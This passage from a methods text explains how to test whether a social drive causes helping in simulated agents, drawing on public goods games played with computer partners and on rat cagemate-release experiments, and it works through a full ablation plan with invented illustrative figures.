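If the agents train with the script, only the one with the drive has a reason to help, so this design separates the drive from reciprocity. Introducing the script only at test time is less informative about the drive, because a selfish agent may have learned in training to help every partner it meets and has no chance to learn that the script is different. It would then look like an agent with the drive, just as the agent that followed the anti-expert looked as if it had a drive for company.

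The selfish agent might instead have learned to watch for repayment and stop helping when none comes. Stopping would show that its policy depends on repayment, but not that an agent with the drive would act differently, because that agent could also learn to give more to partners that repay. The experimenter has to test both agents with a partner that repays and one that doesn't, then compare how much each agent's helping changes.

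A third design is a withdrawal test for the payoff, which introduces the script after training but lets the agent continue learning. The selfish agent now loses 1.5 each time it helps, so its helping should fade, while the agent with the drive gains 0.5 and should keep helping. As with the reputation drive, the comparison needs copies of both agents that continue training with the normal partner.

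Training with a substitute can remove the experience an agent needs to learn a behavior, as well as the payoff for it. Without an expert, agents in the sphere world never learned to experiment, although experimenting would have earned them reward. Similarly, a selfish agent that fails to help after training with the script may be responding to the loss of repayment, or may never have learned how to help. The agent with the drive provides a check, because if it learns to help with the same script, the script doesn't prevent the skill from being learned.

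### When the partner is merely unfamiliar

The main objection to changing partners at test is that an unfamiliar partner can disrupt an agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to payoffs. A neural network may respond erratically to anything that wasn't in its training. If an agent stops helping when a script replaces its partner, it might have detected that the script doesn't help in return, or it might be responding erratically to the script's odd movements.

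This effect can be strong. In the sphere world, agents that had trained with the expert always present followed it well but couldn't continue when it disappeared, because they had never had to remember the route. Agents that had trained with expert dropout, where the expert was sometimes removed, could continue alone. An experimenter who tested only the first group might have concluded that the task requires a partner.

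One remedy is to check whether the agent can still do other things. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map, having lost its general ability to act. It kept that ability with the anti-expert, still navigating skillfully around obstacles. In a food-sharing test, if the agent stops sharing but still finds food and feeds itself, general confusion is a less likely reason, though the agent could still be confused about the partner alone.

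To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of losing repayment, the experimenter can use two new partners that look and move alike and differ only in whether they repay. Suppose an agent helps its familiar partner in 80% of trials, the repaying new partner in 60%, and the non-repaying new partner in 20%. The drop from 80% to 60% is due to unfamiliarity, and the further drop to 20% is due to the loss of repayment. Without the repaying new partner, the experimenter would attribute the whole 60-point drop to the loss of repayment. When the partner is a recording, the corresponding control is a new partner that moves in the same style but responds to the agent.

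Varying the partners during training also helps. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training agents with noisy experts and with experts that have other goals, so that the agents learn whom to follow. Shah and colleagues found related evidence in another experiment, where agents collected shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, collected too many shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced worlds without monsters and behaved correctly.

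But adding new partners to training changes the payoffs as well as making the partners familiar. In the example above, helping returns 2.5 on average when every partner repays half the time. If 40% of partners never repay, the average falls to 1.5, which equals what the agent gives up by helping. Above that share, a selfish agent that can't tell which partners never repay does better by never helping. The experimenter should therefore keep the share well below 40%, or add partners that vary in appearance and movement but all repay at the usual rate.

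The experimenter can also resume learning briefly. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it can learn to do it well much faster than an agent starting from scratch. If helping returns after a few episodes with the new partner, the agent probably still had the skill and needed only to adjust. The experimenter should run this test with the drive on and with it off, because even brief learning lets the new payoffs affect the policy. If helping returns only with the drive on, the drive is a more likely cause than growing familiarity with the partner, which should increase helping in both conditions.

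## People who contribute to groups of computers

Experimenters can't set a person's social drives to zero. To find out how much of people's giving comes from concern for others, economists instead had people play cooperation games with computers, which gain nothing from a person's generosity.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player divides some money between a private account and a group project that pays everyone. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) used groups of four and gave each player 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Players earned 1 cent for each token they kept, while each token they contributed earned half a cent for each of the four players, or 2 cents in total.

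The table shows earnings in cents for one round in which each player contributes either everything or nothing.

| Number who contribute all 50 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 125 |
| 4 | 100 | – |

The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns 25 cents more by keeping everything, whatever the others do, so a player who wants only money should contribute nothing. In experiments, people contribute a lot at first, then less in later rounds.

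Economists had two explanations. One is that people care about others in their group, or want to match them, and give less after meeting free riders. The other, which economists call confusion, is that people wrongly think contributing makes them money and give less as they learn that it doesn't.

James Andreoni tried to separate confusion from social motives in 1995 with a version of the game that paid players by rank. The lowest contributor got 95 cents, the next lowest 87 cents, and so on. Because the total was fixed, contributing couldn't make the group richer, so he attributed any contributions to confusion. He concluded that confusion and social motives were about equally important. But the ranked game has different payoffs and more complicated instructions than the ordinary one, so he could only set upper and lower limits on the share of contributions due to each.

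### How much giving was confusion?

Houser and Kurzban kept the ordinary payoffs and changed the partners. Twenty people played in groups of four, and 32 others each played with three partners they knew were computers. Before each round, these players saw on screen how much the computers would contribute in total, with a reminder that their own choice wouldn't affect it. The computers gave as much as three average people had given in the same round of the human game.

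Houser and Kurzban assumed that all giving to computers came from confusion, and that people were equally confused whether they were grouped with computers or with other people. Under these assumptions, the share of giving to people that comes from confusion is the amount given to computers divided by the amount given to people.

| | First round | Last round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed with people | 62% | 51% | 52.8% |
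| Tokens contributed with computers | 46% | 14% | 28.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 16 | 37 | 24.2 |
| Share put down to confusion | 74% | 27% | 54% |

They reported the 54%, and the shares for single rounds come from the same division. They also concluded that falling confusion could explain the whole decline in giving.

However, the same subtraction implies that social giving more than doubled during the game, from 16 points to 37. People may have become more generous as they came to understand the game, or those playing with computers may have learned faster because they knew the computers' contributions in advance. In the second case, more confusion remained in the human groups, and 54% is too low. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that their design could have this bias.

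Concern for others may not explain all of the remaining 46% either. The human groups stayed together for ten rounds, so a selfish player could contribute early to encourage others to contribute later. This strategy doesn't work with computers whose choices are fixed. It also doesn't work in the last round, when people still gave 51% to human groups and 14% to computers. That last-round gap is the experiment's best evidence for social motives.

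*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2008), a comment on the original, kept people confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning under these conditions explained 41% of the change in contributions in the standard game, and the paper treats this figure as a lower bound.

### People who match computers

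Later experiments tested a more specific claim, which economists had often made, that conditional cooperation is a sign that people care about fairness. A conditional cooperator gives more when the others give more. The strategy method measures this by having players state in advance how much they would contribute for each average amount their groupmates might give.

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) gave this task to 72 people whose groupmates were computers. The players divided into the same types seen in earlier studies with human groupmates. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half were conditional cooperators, and that these conditional cooperators misunderstood the game more often than free riders did.

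One comprehension question was whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but someone who thinks it does has a selfish reason to match the others. Such a player may have mistaken the game for a Stag Hunt, where cooperating earns the most if the others cooperate too. In a 2016 University of Oxford statement, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, Burton-Chellew says many conditional cooperators seemed to think generosity would make them money.

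The 2016 study had to compare its players with people in other studies. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) instead had 845 people complete the task with both human and computer groupmates. Each player had 20 units of money and got back 0.4 units for each unit contributed.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
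| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Players contributed 89% as much to computers as to people. Only 7% behaved as Burton-Chellew and colleagues would expect of someone who understands the game and cares about fairness, cooperating conditionally with people and giving nothing to computers.

The 7% probably underestimates how many people have social motives, because it leaves out anyone who is both generous and a little confused. Completing the task twice may also have encouraged players to repeat their answers. We can avoid this problem by looking only at the first task in the sessions that presented the two tasks in sequence. Players who started with people gave 7.1 on average, and those who started with computers gave 6.0, or 85% as much. That is still far above Houser and Kurzban's 54%, perhaps because their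 players had ten rounds to learn. It is closer to the 74% in their first round.

### Social habits and computers

People who contribute to computers may understand the payoffs but carry over social habits from dealing with people. In daily life, partners in a shared project are nearly always people, so someone can habitually match others without checking who benefits. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who knew their opponent was a computer still cooperated about 60% of the time and treated it as though it had put in effort. If social habits carry over, giving to computers comes partly from a social motive, and subtracting it underestimates how much social motives matter.

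Burton-Chellew and colleagues reply that their players saw only dry technical instructions, with no lifelike robot to trigger a social response. They add that a habit that misfires with computers could also misfire with anonymous strangers in a laboratory. If so, giving to those strangers wouldn't show that a person wants to benefit them. This is a good argument against treating contributions as a direct measure of concern, but in making it they concede that the behavior may have a social cause.

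There is some evidence that people contribute to groups of computers because they are confused. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) point out in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Ferraro and Vossler found people gave less to these groups when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". If people gave out of social habit, they should give at least as much when asked for donations. The word "investment", which Houser and Kurzban's instructions also used, suggests that the money will earn a profit.

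In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, people did not contribute significantly more when each contribution produced a larger benefit. People who care how much others gain should give more in that case, and so should people who mistakenly hope to profit from contributing. A habit of giving a customary amount explains the result better than either motive.

### What else changes when the partner is a computer

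Replacing a person with a computer can also change whether players think they can influence their partner's choices. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, some players thought they could influence a human partner but not a computer, which gave them a selfish reason to cooperate more with the human.

In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023) had 41 men play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against what they believed were a person, a computer and a roulette wheel. The same program controlled all three. The men cooperated about equally with the person and the computer, and around 40% more often with either than with the roulette wheel. Cogoni and colleagues suggest that people now see computers as too human to serve as a non-social control.

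The payoffs could also explain this result. The player moved first, and the program answered cooperation with cooperation 67% of the time and defection with defection 90% of the time. Mutual cooperation paid each player €2, mutual defection paid each €1, and a lone defector got €3 while the cooperator got nothing. Cooperating therefore earned €1.34 on average (0.67 × 2), and defecting earned €1.20 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). A selfish player who expected the computer to respond to the first move had a reason to cooperate with it, but would defect against a roulette wheel that seemed to ignore that move. Houser and Kurzban prevented this reasoning by telling players that the computers' choices were fixed.

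### The dispute over confusion

The dispute began before the 2016 study. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games*, objected that researchers had inferred social preferences after the fact from game results. In related experiments, people put money into a "black box" without knowing others were involved, and their contributions declined much as they do in the ordinary game. Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, answered a paper that attributed social choices to mistakes that disappear with learning. He argued that evidence from brain research and from comparisons across experimental treatments and cultures shows that people are prosocial, not mistaken.

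Camerer's strongest point is the range of this evidence, since confusion about one game can't explain all of it. But we can't tell from the existence of social preferences elsewhere how much of the giving in a particular public goods game comes from them. Burton-Chellew and colleagues do not claim that confusion explains everything or that social preferences don't exist.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) challenged the 2016 result most directly, in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave players more training and didn't let them start until they had answered the practice questions correctly. By their own measure, at most 4% of players then misunderstood the game. Players gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of behavioral types differed too. Wang and colleagues think social norms may be the main reason people gave to computers.

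Two letters disputed Wang and colleagues' conclusion. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) noted that 74% of players in the second experiment still gave the wrong answer to the 2016 study's question. A player can know what to do when told the others' contributions, yet wrongly believe that their own contribution will influence the others in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström objected that there was no comparison group with the usual amount of training, and that players still gave substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

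Attempts to change people's understanding haven't settled whether they contribute because they are confused. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* found that telling players which strategies maximize their own income and the group's had no significant effect on contributions. This is evidence against confusion if the players absorbed the information. However, *Is intuition really cooperative?* found that longer instructions reduced the share of players who understood the dilemma from 43% to 32%, so explaining the payoffs doesn't reliably remove confusion.

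Many players misunderstand the payoffs, and the evidence suggests that this causes some of their giving. But the last round of Houser and Kurzban's game and the experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that people also give more because their partners are human. The share attributed to each cause depends on the instructions, the players' experience and how one counts giving to a computer.

### Separating the two causes in simulated agents

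If an agent keeps giving when nobody can benefit, its behavior doesn't show that it gives because of the benefit to others. It may still have a social drive, because a built-in drive may respond to a cue, as when a gosling follows a boot, and a scripted partner may supply the same cue as a real one.

Suppose agents play the four-player game above with a drive weight of λ = 0.5. Each token an agent contributes reduces its own payoff by 0.5 and gives the three partners 1.5 in total, so the drive adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and contributing has a net value of +0.25. The experimenter then replaces the partners with scripted dummies that look the same but have no rewards or needs. If the program calculates the drive from real gains, the 0.75 disappears and the net value falls to −0.5, but if it counts tokens given to anything that looks like a player, the net value stays at +0.25.

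An agent without the drive may also contribute because it has misjudged the payoffs. The table shows what each agent should do after enough learning.

| Reason for contributing | With real partners | With dummies | Social reward per token given to dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate estimate of its own payoff | Stops | Stops | 0 |
| Drive based on partners' real gains | Continues | Stops | 0 |
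| Drive based on a cue | Continues | Continues | 0.75 |

Economists can't observe the last column in people. With simulated agents, the experimenter can record the social reward at every step and see whether dummies trigger it. The experimenter can also compare the agent's predicted return from contributing with its actual return, which checks for confusion more directly than a quiz does. The agent has to keep learning throughout, as in a withdrawal test.

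The experimenter can also check the assumption behind Houser and Kurzban's subtraction, which is that agents with the drive give as much to dummies as agents without it give to real partners. Suppose agents with the drive give 50% of their tokens to real partners and 30% to dummies. Subtraction would attribute 20 percentage points to the drive. But if agents trained without the drive give only 10% to real partners, the drive accounts for 40 points, twice as much.

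Finally, the experimenter can change what triggers the drive. Agents trained with a cue-based drive should give to dummies but not to a real beneficiary that lacks the cue. If the experimenter makes the drive depend on real gains instead and retrains the agents, this pattern should reverse, provided the agents can tell dummies from real beneficiaries.

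## Rats that free a trapped rat

Economists could tell players that their partners were computers with nothing to gain. Researchers can't tell rats this, so they vary what is in the trap, what follows the rescue and what else the helper could do. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping its door to one side.

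### Who opened the tube

Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. Nobody trained the rats to open the door. If a free rat hadn't opened it by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway, and one of the rats then opened it the rest of the way. Only openings before the set time counted. The table shows how many rats opened the door consistently by the end.

| Condition | Free rats | Consistent openers |
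|---|---|---|
| Cagemate in the tube | 30 | 23 |
| Toy rat in the tube | 8 | 1 |
| Empty tube | 20 | 2 |
| Empty tube, with a free cagemate behind a perforated screen | 12 | 2 |

Rats with a trapped cagemate took about seven days to learn to open the door. After that, they opened it soon after entering the arena, used the same movement each time and no longer froze when the door fell. All six females and 17 of the 24 males became openers.

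The controls show that the rats weren't opening the door for its own sake, and that having another rat nearby wasn't enough to make them do it. But opening the door didn't bring the helper company in any of the three control conditions, so they don't rule out company as the motive. The experiment lacked a control in which opening the door let the helper meet a calm rat. The halfway openings add to the problem because they showed slow learners that an open door led to company before they had opened it themselves.

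### A separate exit and a tube of chocolate

To test whether the rats wanted company, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the apparatus so that the freed rat came out into a separate arena. They started 12 new pairs on the ordinary version and dropped three free rats that weren't opening the door by the end of that stage. The other nine went through two more stages, lasting 29 and 27 days, one with a cagemate in the tube and one with the tube empty. They kept opening the door for a cagemate but eventually stopped when the tube was empty. The four that had the empty tube first started opening the door again once it held a cagemate.

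A general habit of opening doors can't explain this difference. But all nine rats had learned the task when opening the door did bring company, so the sight or smell of a trapped cagemate may have become a signal that company was coming, while an empty tube never had.

In another experiment, nine free rats each faced two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, they opened both equally quickly, whereas six rats given chocolate and an empty tube opened the chocolate tube first. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that freeing a cagemate is worth about as much to a rat as chocolate. But speed is only a rough measure of value here, because the rat could have both, and the amount of chocolate it gave up is more informative. Helpers ate 3.5 chips on average, although they could have eaten all five before opening the other tube, while rats with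 no cagemate to free ate 4.8. We can't tell from the experiment whether the helpers gave up food to free the cagemate or to have its company.

Later accounts sometimes describe a clearer result than the experiment found. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) adapts the experiment into a test case where a hungry rat frees its cagemate before going for the chocolate. The rats in the original experiment showed no preference for freeing the cagemate first.

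### The same conditions in a different order

In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued that the rats were seeking social contact. According to Blystad's *Investigating social behaviour in animals* (2021), their explanation also included a fear of new objects that fades with time, which would drive a trapped rat out of an unfamiliar tube at first but not later. Silberberg's group repeated the release experiment, but started their rats on the version that prevents contact.

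| Phase | Did opening bring company? | What the free rats did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Opened less often and more slowly over time |
| 2 | Yes | Opened more quickly |
| 3 (27 sessions) | No | Kept opening as quickly as before |

The third phase matches the 2011 result, and the first phase provides the missing comparison. Opening the door freed a trapped rat in both phases, so the wish to free it can't explain why the rats behaved differently, but their experience of company in the second phase can.

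Silberberg and colleagues also found that experienced rats kept touching the door when this no longer freed the trapped rat. Rats therefore kept opening the door for a long time without gaining company, but also without achieving a rescue. The third phase was apparently too short, as a withdrawal test, for unrewarded behavior to fade.

The first phase also has a weakness, because a failure to learn would look like a lack of motive. In this apparatus, the helper opened a rear door by touching a front one, so it may not have worked out what its action did. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had noticed in preliminary tests that some rats gave up for good after failing on the first few days.

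Training the rats beforehand to open the door removes this difficulty. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), trained rats opened the tube more often and sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty, though less readily than for food. The comparison with food means little, because the rats were hungry during the food trials and well fed during the cagemate trials. The rats could also meet the cagemate after opening the tube, so a better test would start trained rats on the version without contact.

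*Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) reports that after a series of trials with a trapped rat, free rats kept opening the box when it was empty. This further complicates the 2011 result. Rats that have learned to open the door can apparently continue without anyone to rescue, at least for a while, so it isn't clear how much the cagemate mattered once a rat knew the task.

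### Rescue without a reunion

Cox and Reichel (2019), in *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction*, built a task in which a rat could help a distressed rat without being rewarded with social contact. The helper rats learned the task and remembered it later. This is the strongest evidence against the view that rats help only to get social contact.

But when Cox and Reichel made the rats work harder and harder for each rescue, the rats gave up sooner if the rescue didn't lead to contact. The simplest explanation is that helping had two sources of reward and preventing contact removed one of them.

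Choice tests also show how attractive company is. Rats that could either free a trapped rat or visit an unrestrained one have not preferred the trapped rat. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found an apparent exception in 2017, when rats preferred releasing a rat from a pool of water to releasing one on dry ground. Five further experiments traced this preference to the contact that followed and to the appeal of being near the water. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) attributes similar behavior in mice to interest in the restraining device.

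In all these tasks, the act that helps the trapped animal also changes something for the helper, such as who is nearby, what it hears or what it can explore. An experimenter who removes one of these gains has to check that the others haven't taken its place.

### Is the trapped rat distressed?

Opening the tube can be a response to distress only if the trapped rat is distressed. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found alarm calls in about 15% of their sound samples when a cagemate was in the tube, compared with 3–5% when the tube was empty or held a toy. They thought the calls were too rare for the helper to be opening the tube just to stop them. Other research has found that restraint raises stress hormones.

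Blystad, Asare and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Release Paradigm*, compared how often freed rats and their rescuers entered the tube after the release. If being in the tube is unpleasant, the freed rat should avoid it more than its rescuer does. In 14 pairs, the two rats entered about equally often. The pairs also made more of the high-pitched calls associated with positive states before the release than after it. Hachiga, Silberberg and colleagues (2020) made a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Rats (Rattus norvegicus) find occupancy of a restraint tube rewarding*.

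These results don't show that trapped rats feel no distress, because a rat can leave an open tube whenever it likes, and it might enjoy a shelter but still dislike being locked in it. In the 2023 experiment, restraint also lasted at most five minutes, background noise ruined the recordings of negative calls, and the microphone couldn't show which rat was calling. The results are still a good reason to measure distress in each experiment.

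If a helper shares the trapped rat's distress, having been trapped itself might also affect how it helps. The 2023 review *Why help others?* describes formerly trapped rats that helped faster when the roles were reversed. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found no such improvement, probably because its rats already opened the box most of the time.

### Three motives and the results they predict

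A rat may open the tube because it wants the other rat's distress to end, because that distress upsets it and it wants relief, or because it wants company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't distinguish between the first two motives. The table shows how a helper with each motive should behave once it has had enough time to learn.

| What the helper wants | Partner distressed, no contact after release | Partner calm, contact after release | Partner distressed, no contact, helper can get away |
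|---|---|---|---|
| An end to the partner's distress | Opens | Doesn't open | Opens |
| Relief from its own distress | Opens | Doesn't open | Leaves if that is easier |
| Company | Doesn't open | Opens | Doesn't open |

Blocking contact and removing distress each separate the desire for company from the other two motives, concern for the partner and relief of the helper's own distress. Neither control separates those two from each other, because opening the tube satisfies both. To separate them, experimenters need to give the helper another way to escape its distress.

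Prairie voles provide some evidence for the middle column. *Why help others?* reports that voles opened a door for a companion soaking in water but were less inclined to do so when it wasn't soaking. A wish for company shouldn't depend on whether the companion is wet. But since water can attract rats, a strict version would keep the pool in both conditions and change only whether the companion is in it. Dogs allow a cleaner comparison. In *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners* (2020), the trapped partner was the dog's owner. An owner can act upset in one trial and calm in another, and the dog gets the same reunion either way.

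In 2019, Carvalheiro and colleagues tested whether rats help to relieve their own discomfort by giving them a way out of the arena. These rats helped less often and more slowly than rats that had to stay. This suggests that relieving their own discomfort was part of the motive, although the discomfort may have come from the bright arena as much as from the other rat's distress. Han, Chen and colleagues tested 108 rats in an adapted version of the same apparatus for their 2023 preprint, *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*. They concluded that the main motives were social contact and an interesting environment, and that relieving the helper's own distress played a smaller part.

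The other rat's company probably explains much of the original result, but Cox and Reichel's experiment suggests that something else contributes. It is still unclear whether that is concern for the other rat or discomfort at its distress.

### Both motives may be innate

Showing that rats free a trapped cagemate without food or prior training is evidence of some social drive, but it doesn't identify which one. Rats may be born with a wish for company, a reaction to another rat's distress, or both. They may also learn which rats to help. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014) found that rats helped strangers of another strain only after living with a rat of that strain, much as a gosling has to learn what to follow.

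The same mistake is possible with artificial agents. If the experimenter removes an agent's company drive and distress drive together and the agent stops opening the box, at least one of the drives mattered. The experimenter has to switch them off separately to find out which, as with company and curiosity in the artificial fish.

### A rescue that gives the helper nothing

In the trapped-box test by Jaques and colleagues, the freed partner stayed around, so the agent could still influence it. A simulation can remove this gain along with the others. The helper sees a partner in a box and can pull a lever. When it does, a shutter closes and the partner leaves through a far door into an area with its own food. The two never meet again, and the episode lasts equally long whatever happens. The shutter also closes when the lever is disconnected and the partner stays trapped, so the helper never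 sees whether the rescue worked.

This would be impossible with rats, because a rat can respond to another's relief only if it perceives some sign of it. Cutting off all information would remove the motive too. A simulation can reward the helper for the partner's relief without showing the helper any sign of that relief, as in Yoshida and Man's affective condition.

Suppose pulling the lever reduces the helper's own payoff by 2, and a partner that isn't freed will be distressed for 20 more steps. An agent that loses 0.2 for every step its partner is distressed avoids losing 4 by pulling the lever, for a net gain of 2. An agent that loses 0.2 for every step it hears distress calls also gains 2. An agent that earns 0.2 for every step beside a free partner never gets that reward here, so pulling the lever leaves it 2 worse off.

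To tell the first two agents apart, the experimenter can add another lever that muffles the calls but leaves the partner trapped. Pressing it subtracts 1 from the helper's reward. The second agent now does better by muffling the calls, for a net gain of 3. The first gains nothing from silence and should still free its partner. This lever changes only what the helper hears, unlike an exit from the arena.

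The experimenter can then raise the penalty for a rescue until each agent stops helping, as Cox and Reichel did with the effort required of rats. An agent with both the first and third drives should accept a penalty of up to 8 when the rescue leads to 20 steps of company, but only 4 when it doesn't. Such an agent would help even without contact and work harder when contact follows, as the rats did.

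Each condition needs agents trained from scratch, because Silberberg and colleagues' results show how much earlier experience can matter. It would also help to test agents that have only the company drive in that study's three phases. If those agents kept opening the box long after contact had stopped, persistence in this task would not be evidence of concern for the partner.

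## A full test of one candidate drive, worked through

Researchers added controls to the rat experiments one at a time over more than ten years, and some of the results still fit more than one motive. With simulated agents, an experimenter can plan all the controls before training the first agent. The plan below tests one candidate drive, relief when a partner's distress falls. All the helping rates in it are invented.

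### The drive and the world

A partner sits in a cold glass chamber, hunched and shivering, with frost on the glass. A helper outside collects food and can press a lever to heat the chamber, but the time this takes reduces its food reward by 1.5. Each episode lasts 50 steps whatever happens. The partner follows a script and never repays the helper.

A neural network estimates the partner's distress, d, from the helper's view of the chamber. The estimate runs from 0 to 1. The designer trains this network beforehand and then fixes it, so the drive stays the same while the helper learns. The drive is

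r_soc = d_t − d_{t+1}

With a weight of 2, a helper that brings d from 1 down to 0 earns 2, for a net gain of 0.5.

This formula can fail in other environments. If the chamber turned cold many times in one episode, the helper's gains and losses would nearly cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so it would have little reason to help more than once. Rewarding only the falls creates a worse problem, because a helper that could also cool the chamber would gain by making the partner suffer and then relieving it. The plan avoids both problems by starting each episode with a cold partner and giving the helper no way to cool the chamber.

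The helping rate is the share of test episodes in which the helper presses the lever.

### Four claims of rising strength

"The drive caused the helping" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The drive changed the helping rate in this world | Drive on, against a matched baseline that still receives d as an input | Both kinds of agent help about equally often |
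| It did so through its social content | The drive, against placebo rewards of the same size | Agents with a placebo help as often and as selectively |
| The helping is directed at the partner | Drive on and off, with a live partner and with an inert object | The drive increases lever pressing just as much with the object |
| The effect holds across worlds | The same comparisons in worlds chosen beforehand | The effect disappears or reverses in worlds where the claim predicts it |

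To support the claim about social content, the experimenter needs both placebos described earlier: replayed relief rewards and a flat bonus of 2 for each press. To distinguish the flat bonus from the drive, the experimenter also needs episodes in which the partner is already warm. Only an agent with the bonus should press the lever in those episodes.

Passing the object test would show that the helping depends on a partner's presence, but not that the helper aims to improve the partner's welfare. The network estimates distress from an image, so a helper might prefer to hide the partner behind a shutter, just as an agent that dislikes distress calls would muffle them.

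A drive changes behavior only over a certain range of payoffs, so a claim about many worlds has to name its range, and the experimenter has to choose the test worlds before seeing any results. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, showed how much this choice matters. They reanalyzed published results for several multi-agent algorithms on 14 maps of the video game StarCraft. The algorithm QMIX did better than another, VDN, over all 14 maps, but the difference disappeared on a subset of six with the usual mix of easy, medium and hard maps.

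### One ablation effect with two meanings

To test whether the helping is directed at the partner, the experimenter trains new agents in a world where an inert block replaces the partner. The glass still frosts over, and the lever still heats the chamber. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Live partner | Object, outcome A | Object, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping rate, drive on | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
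| Helping rate, drive off | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Effect of the drive | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Part that depends on the partner | – | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The last row is the statistical interaction, the effect with a live partner minus the effect with the object. An experimenter who ran only the usual ablation would find an effect of 0.50 in both outcomes and couldn't tell them apart.

Outcome A could occur if the network had learned to detect frost. During its training, frosted glass and a distressed partner always appeared together, so either would have served as a sign of distress. The helper would then earn its reward when the frost melts, with or without a partner behind the glass. In outcome B, the network responds to the partner's posture, which a block doesn't have.

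If the program instead read the partner's distress directly from the simulator, outcome B would be almost guaranteed, because a block has no distress. The result would confirm that the code works, as with Sanyal's planner, but it would provide little evidence about a drive that has to rely on appearances.

The test needs to compare helping toward the live partner and the object both with the drive on and with it off. Suppose agents with the drive help the partner at a rate of 0.70 and the object at 0.40, while agents without it help at rates of 0.50 and 0.20. The drive adds 0.20 in both cases, so something else about the partner explains the 0.30 difference between partner and object. With only the drive-on rates, that difference could be mistaken for concern for the partner.

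The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the drive raises helping from 0.50 to 0.80 with a partner and from 0.05 to 0.20 with an object. In percentage points, the drive's effect is twice as large with the partner. In odds (the chance of helping divided by the chance of not helping), the effect is larger with the object, because the drive multiplies the odds by 4.75 with the object and by 4 with the partner. The plan concerns how often the partner gets help, so it uses percentage points.

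### When the payoff and the drive are each enough

So far the helper has had no selfish reason to press the lever. Now suppose the partner repays half the time and each repayment is worth 5, the same payoffs as in the earlier example of a partner replaced by a script. The helper keeps helping if the experimenter removes only the drive, because pressing the lever still gains 1, or only the repayment, because pressing still gains 0.5. Someone who tried only these two changes might conclude that neither the drive nor the repayment matters. But if the experimenter removes both, pressing loses 1.5 and the helper stops.

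Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that it leads researchers to miss causes when they study neural networks by changing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from the language model GPT-2 small, on a task where it must choose the correct one of two names. Removing the main components for this task reduced the model's margin in favor of the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup components roughly tripled their contribution. With the backups held at their normal output, the margin fell by 0.57, which exposed the dependence they had hidden.

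An agent trained without the drive can still learn to help, because it has time to discover that helping is repaid. So in the world with repayment, the drive is enough to produce helping but isn't necessary for it. The drive may still affect when agents learn to help. Relief comes as soon as the chamber warms, while repayment may come much later, so the experimenter should compare the learning curves as well as the final rates of helping.

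With four possible causes, such as relief, repayment, company and curiosity, a full test needs 16 combinations. A smaller design has ten: none of the causes, each one alone, all of them, and all but one. Testing each cause alone shows which are enough by themselves, and removing each one from the full set shows which the others can't replace. This design can miss two causes that work only as a pair if another cause can replace the pair.

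### Training runs are the unit of evidence

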